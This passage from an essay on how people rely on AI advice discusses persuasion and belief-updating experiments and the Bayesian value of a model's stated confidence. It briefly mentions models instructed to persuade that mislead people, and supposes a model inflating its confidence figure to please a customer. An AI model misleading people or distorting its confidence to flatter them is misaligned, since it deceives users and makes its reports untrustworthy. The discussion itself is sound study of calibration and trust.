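Across the four experiments, people who got feedback followed accurate models 67% of the time and inaccurate ones 21%. Without feedback, inaccurate models persuaded people 48% of the time and accurate ones 38%. Jones and colleagues told the model to be as persuasive as possible, so ordinary chatbots may mislead people less. But people who ask a chatbot about a television series are usually in the same position as the participants without feedback, because they don't know the answer and may never find it out.

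Telling people an AI's track record doesn't guarantee that they will use it. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) were told that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% before they saw its answers to 49.8% afterwards. If the AI did as well on these questions as it had before, they could have scored far higher by copying every answer. The more confident participants were at first, the less often they accepted an answer that conflicted with theirs.

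Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 people how likely it was that the person in a photograph was over 21, showed them an AI's verdict ("More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21"), and asked again. Across 60,252 pairs of answers, people's probabilities moved towards the AI's verdict by only 0.07 on average. They moved most when the AI contradicted a view people were nearly certain of. Bayes' rule with a fixed likelihood ratio predicts the opposite. A ratio of 1.83, for example, raises a credence of 0.50 by 0.15 but one of 0.05 by only 0.04. The larger moves needn't be irrational, because someone who was nearly sure may take the disagreement as a sign that they misread the face.

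People's weak response to agreement is harder to defend. Once they thought it more than about 62% likely that someone was over 21, hearing the AI agree barely changed their estimate on average, as if the doctor had learned nothing from her colleague's second opinion. The same patterns appeared among participants who had been told how accurate the AI was, including how often it made each recommendation for people over and under 21.

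### What the listener has to know

A sincere but miscalibrated "70%" is useful to a listener who knows how often the model attaches that figure to right answers and how often to wrong ones. "70%" from this model should raise her credence from 0.30 to 0.44, the same as an accurate "55%" would. Sincerity helps by keeping the record relevant. The model's past "70%" answers are a fair guide to this one if it gives the same figure whenever it is in the same state, but not if it raises the figure to please a customer.

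Knowing only that the model is overconfident helps her little. If its "70%" answers are right somewhere between 40% and 70% of the time, the likelihood ratio lies between 1 and 3.5, and her new credence could be anything from 0.30 to 0.60, so she still couldn't say whether Station A was more likely than not.

Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, doubts that users can have the track record they need. How often a chatbot is right depends on which chatbot it is, what its developers have changed recently, the topic, and how the user phrases the question, so a single percentage would mean little. Users can't rely on style either. People who write like physicists usually know some physics, but a chatbot can write like one whether or not its claims are true. Magnus is right that no general rate for chatbots would help. A developer can still measure how often one version of a model is right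 on one kind of question, but users rarely see such figures, and an update may make them obsolete.

She also needs to know how much of her own evidence the model's figure already reflects, which she can partly control. If she asks about the series before mentioning Station B, the model's report can't depend on her memory, and she can reasonably combine the two. If she mentions Station B first, the figure may already reflect what she remembers, and counting her memory again would push her credence in Station A too low.
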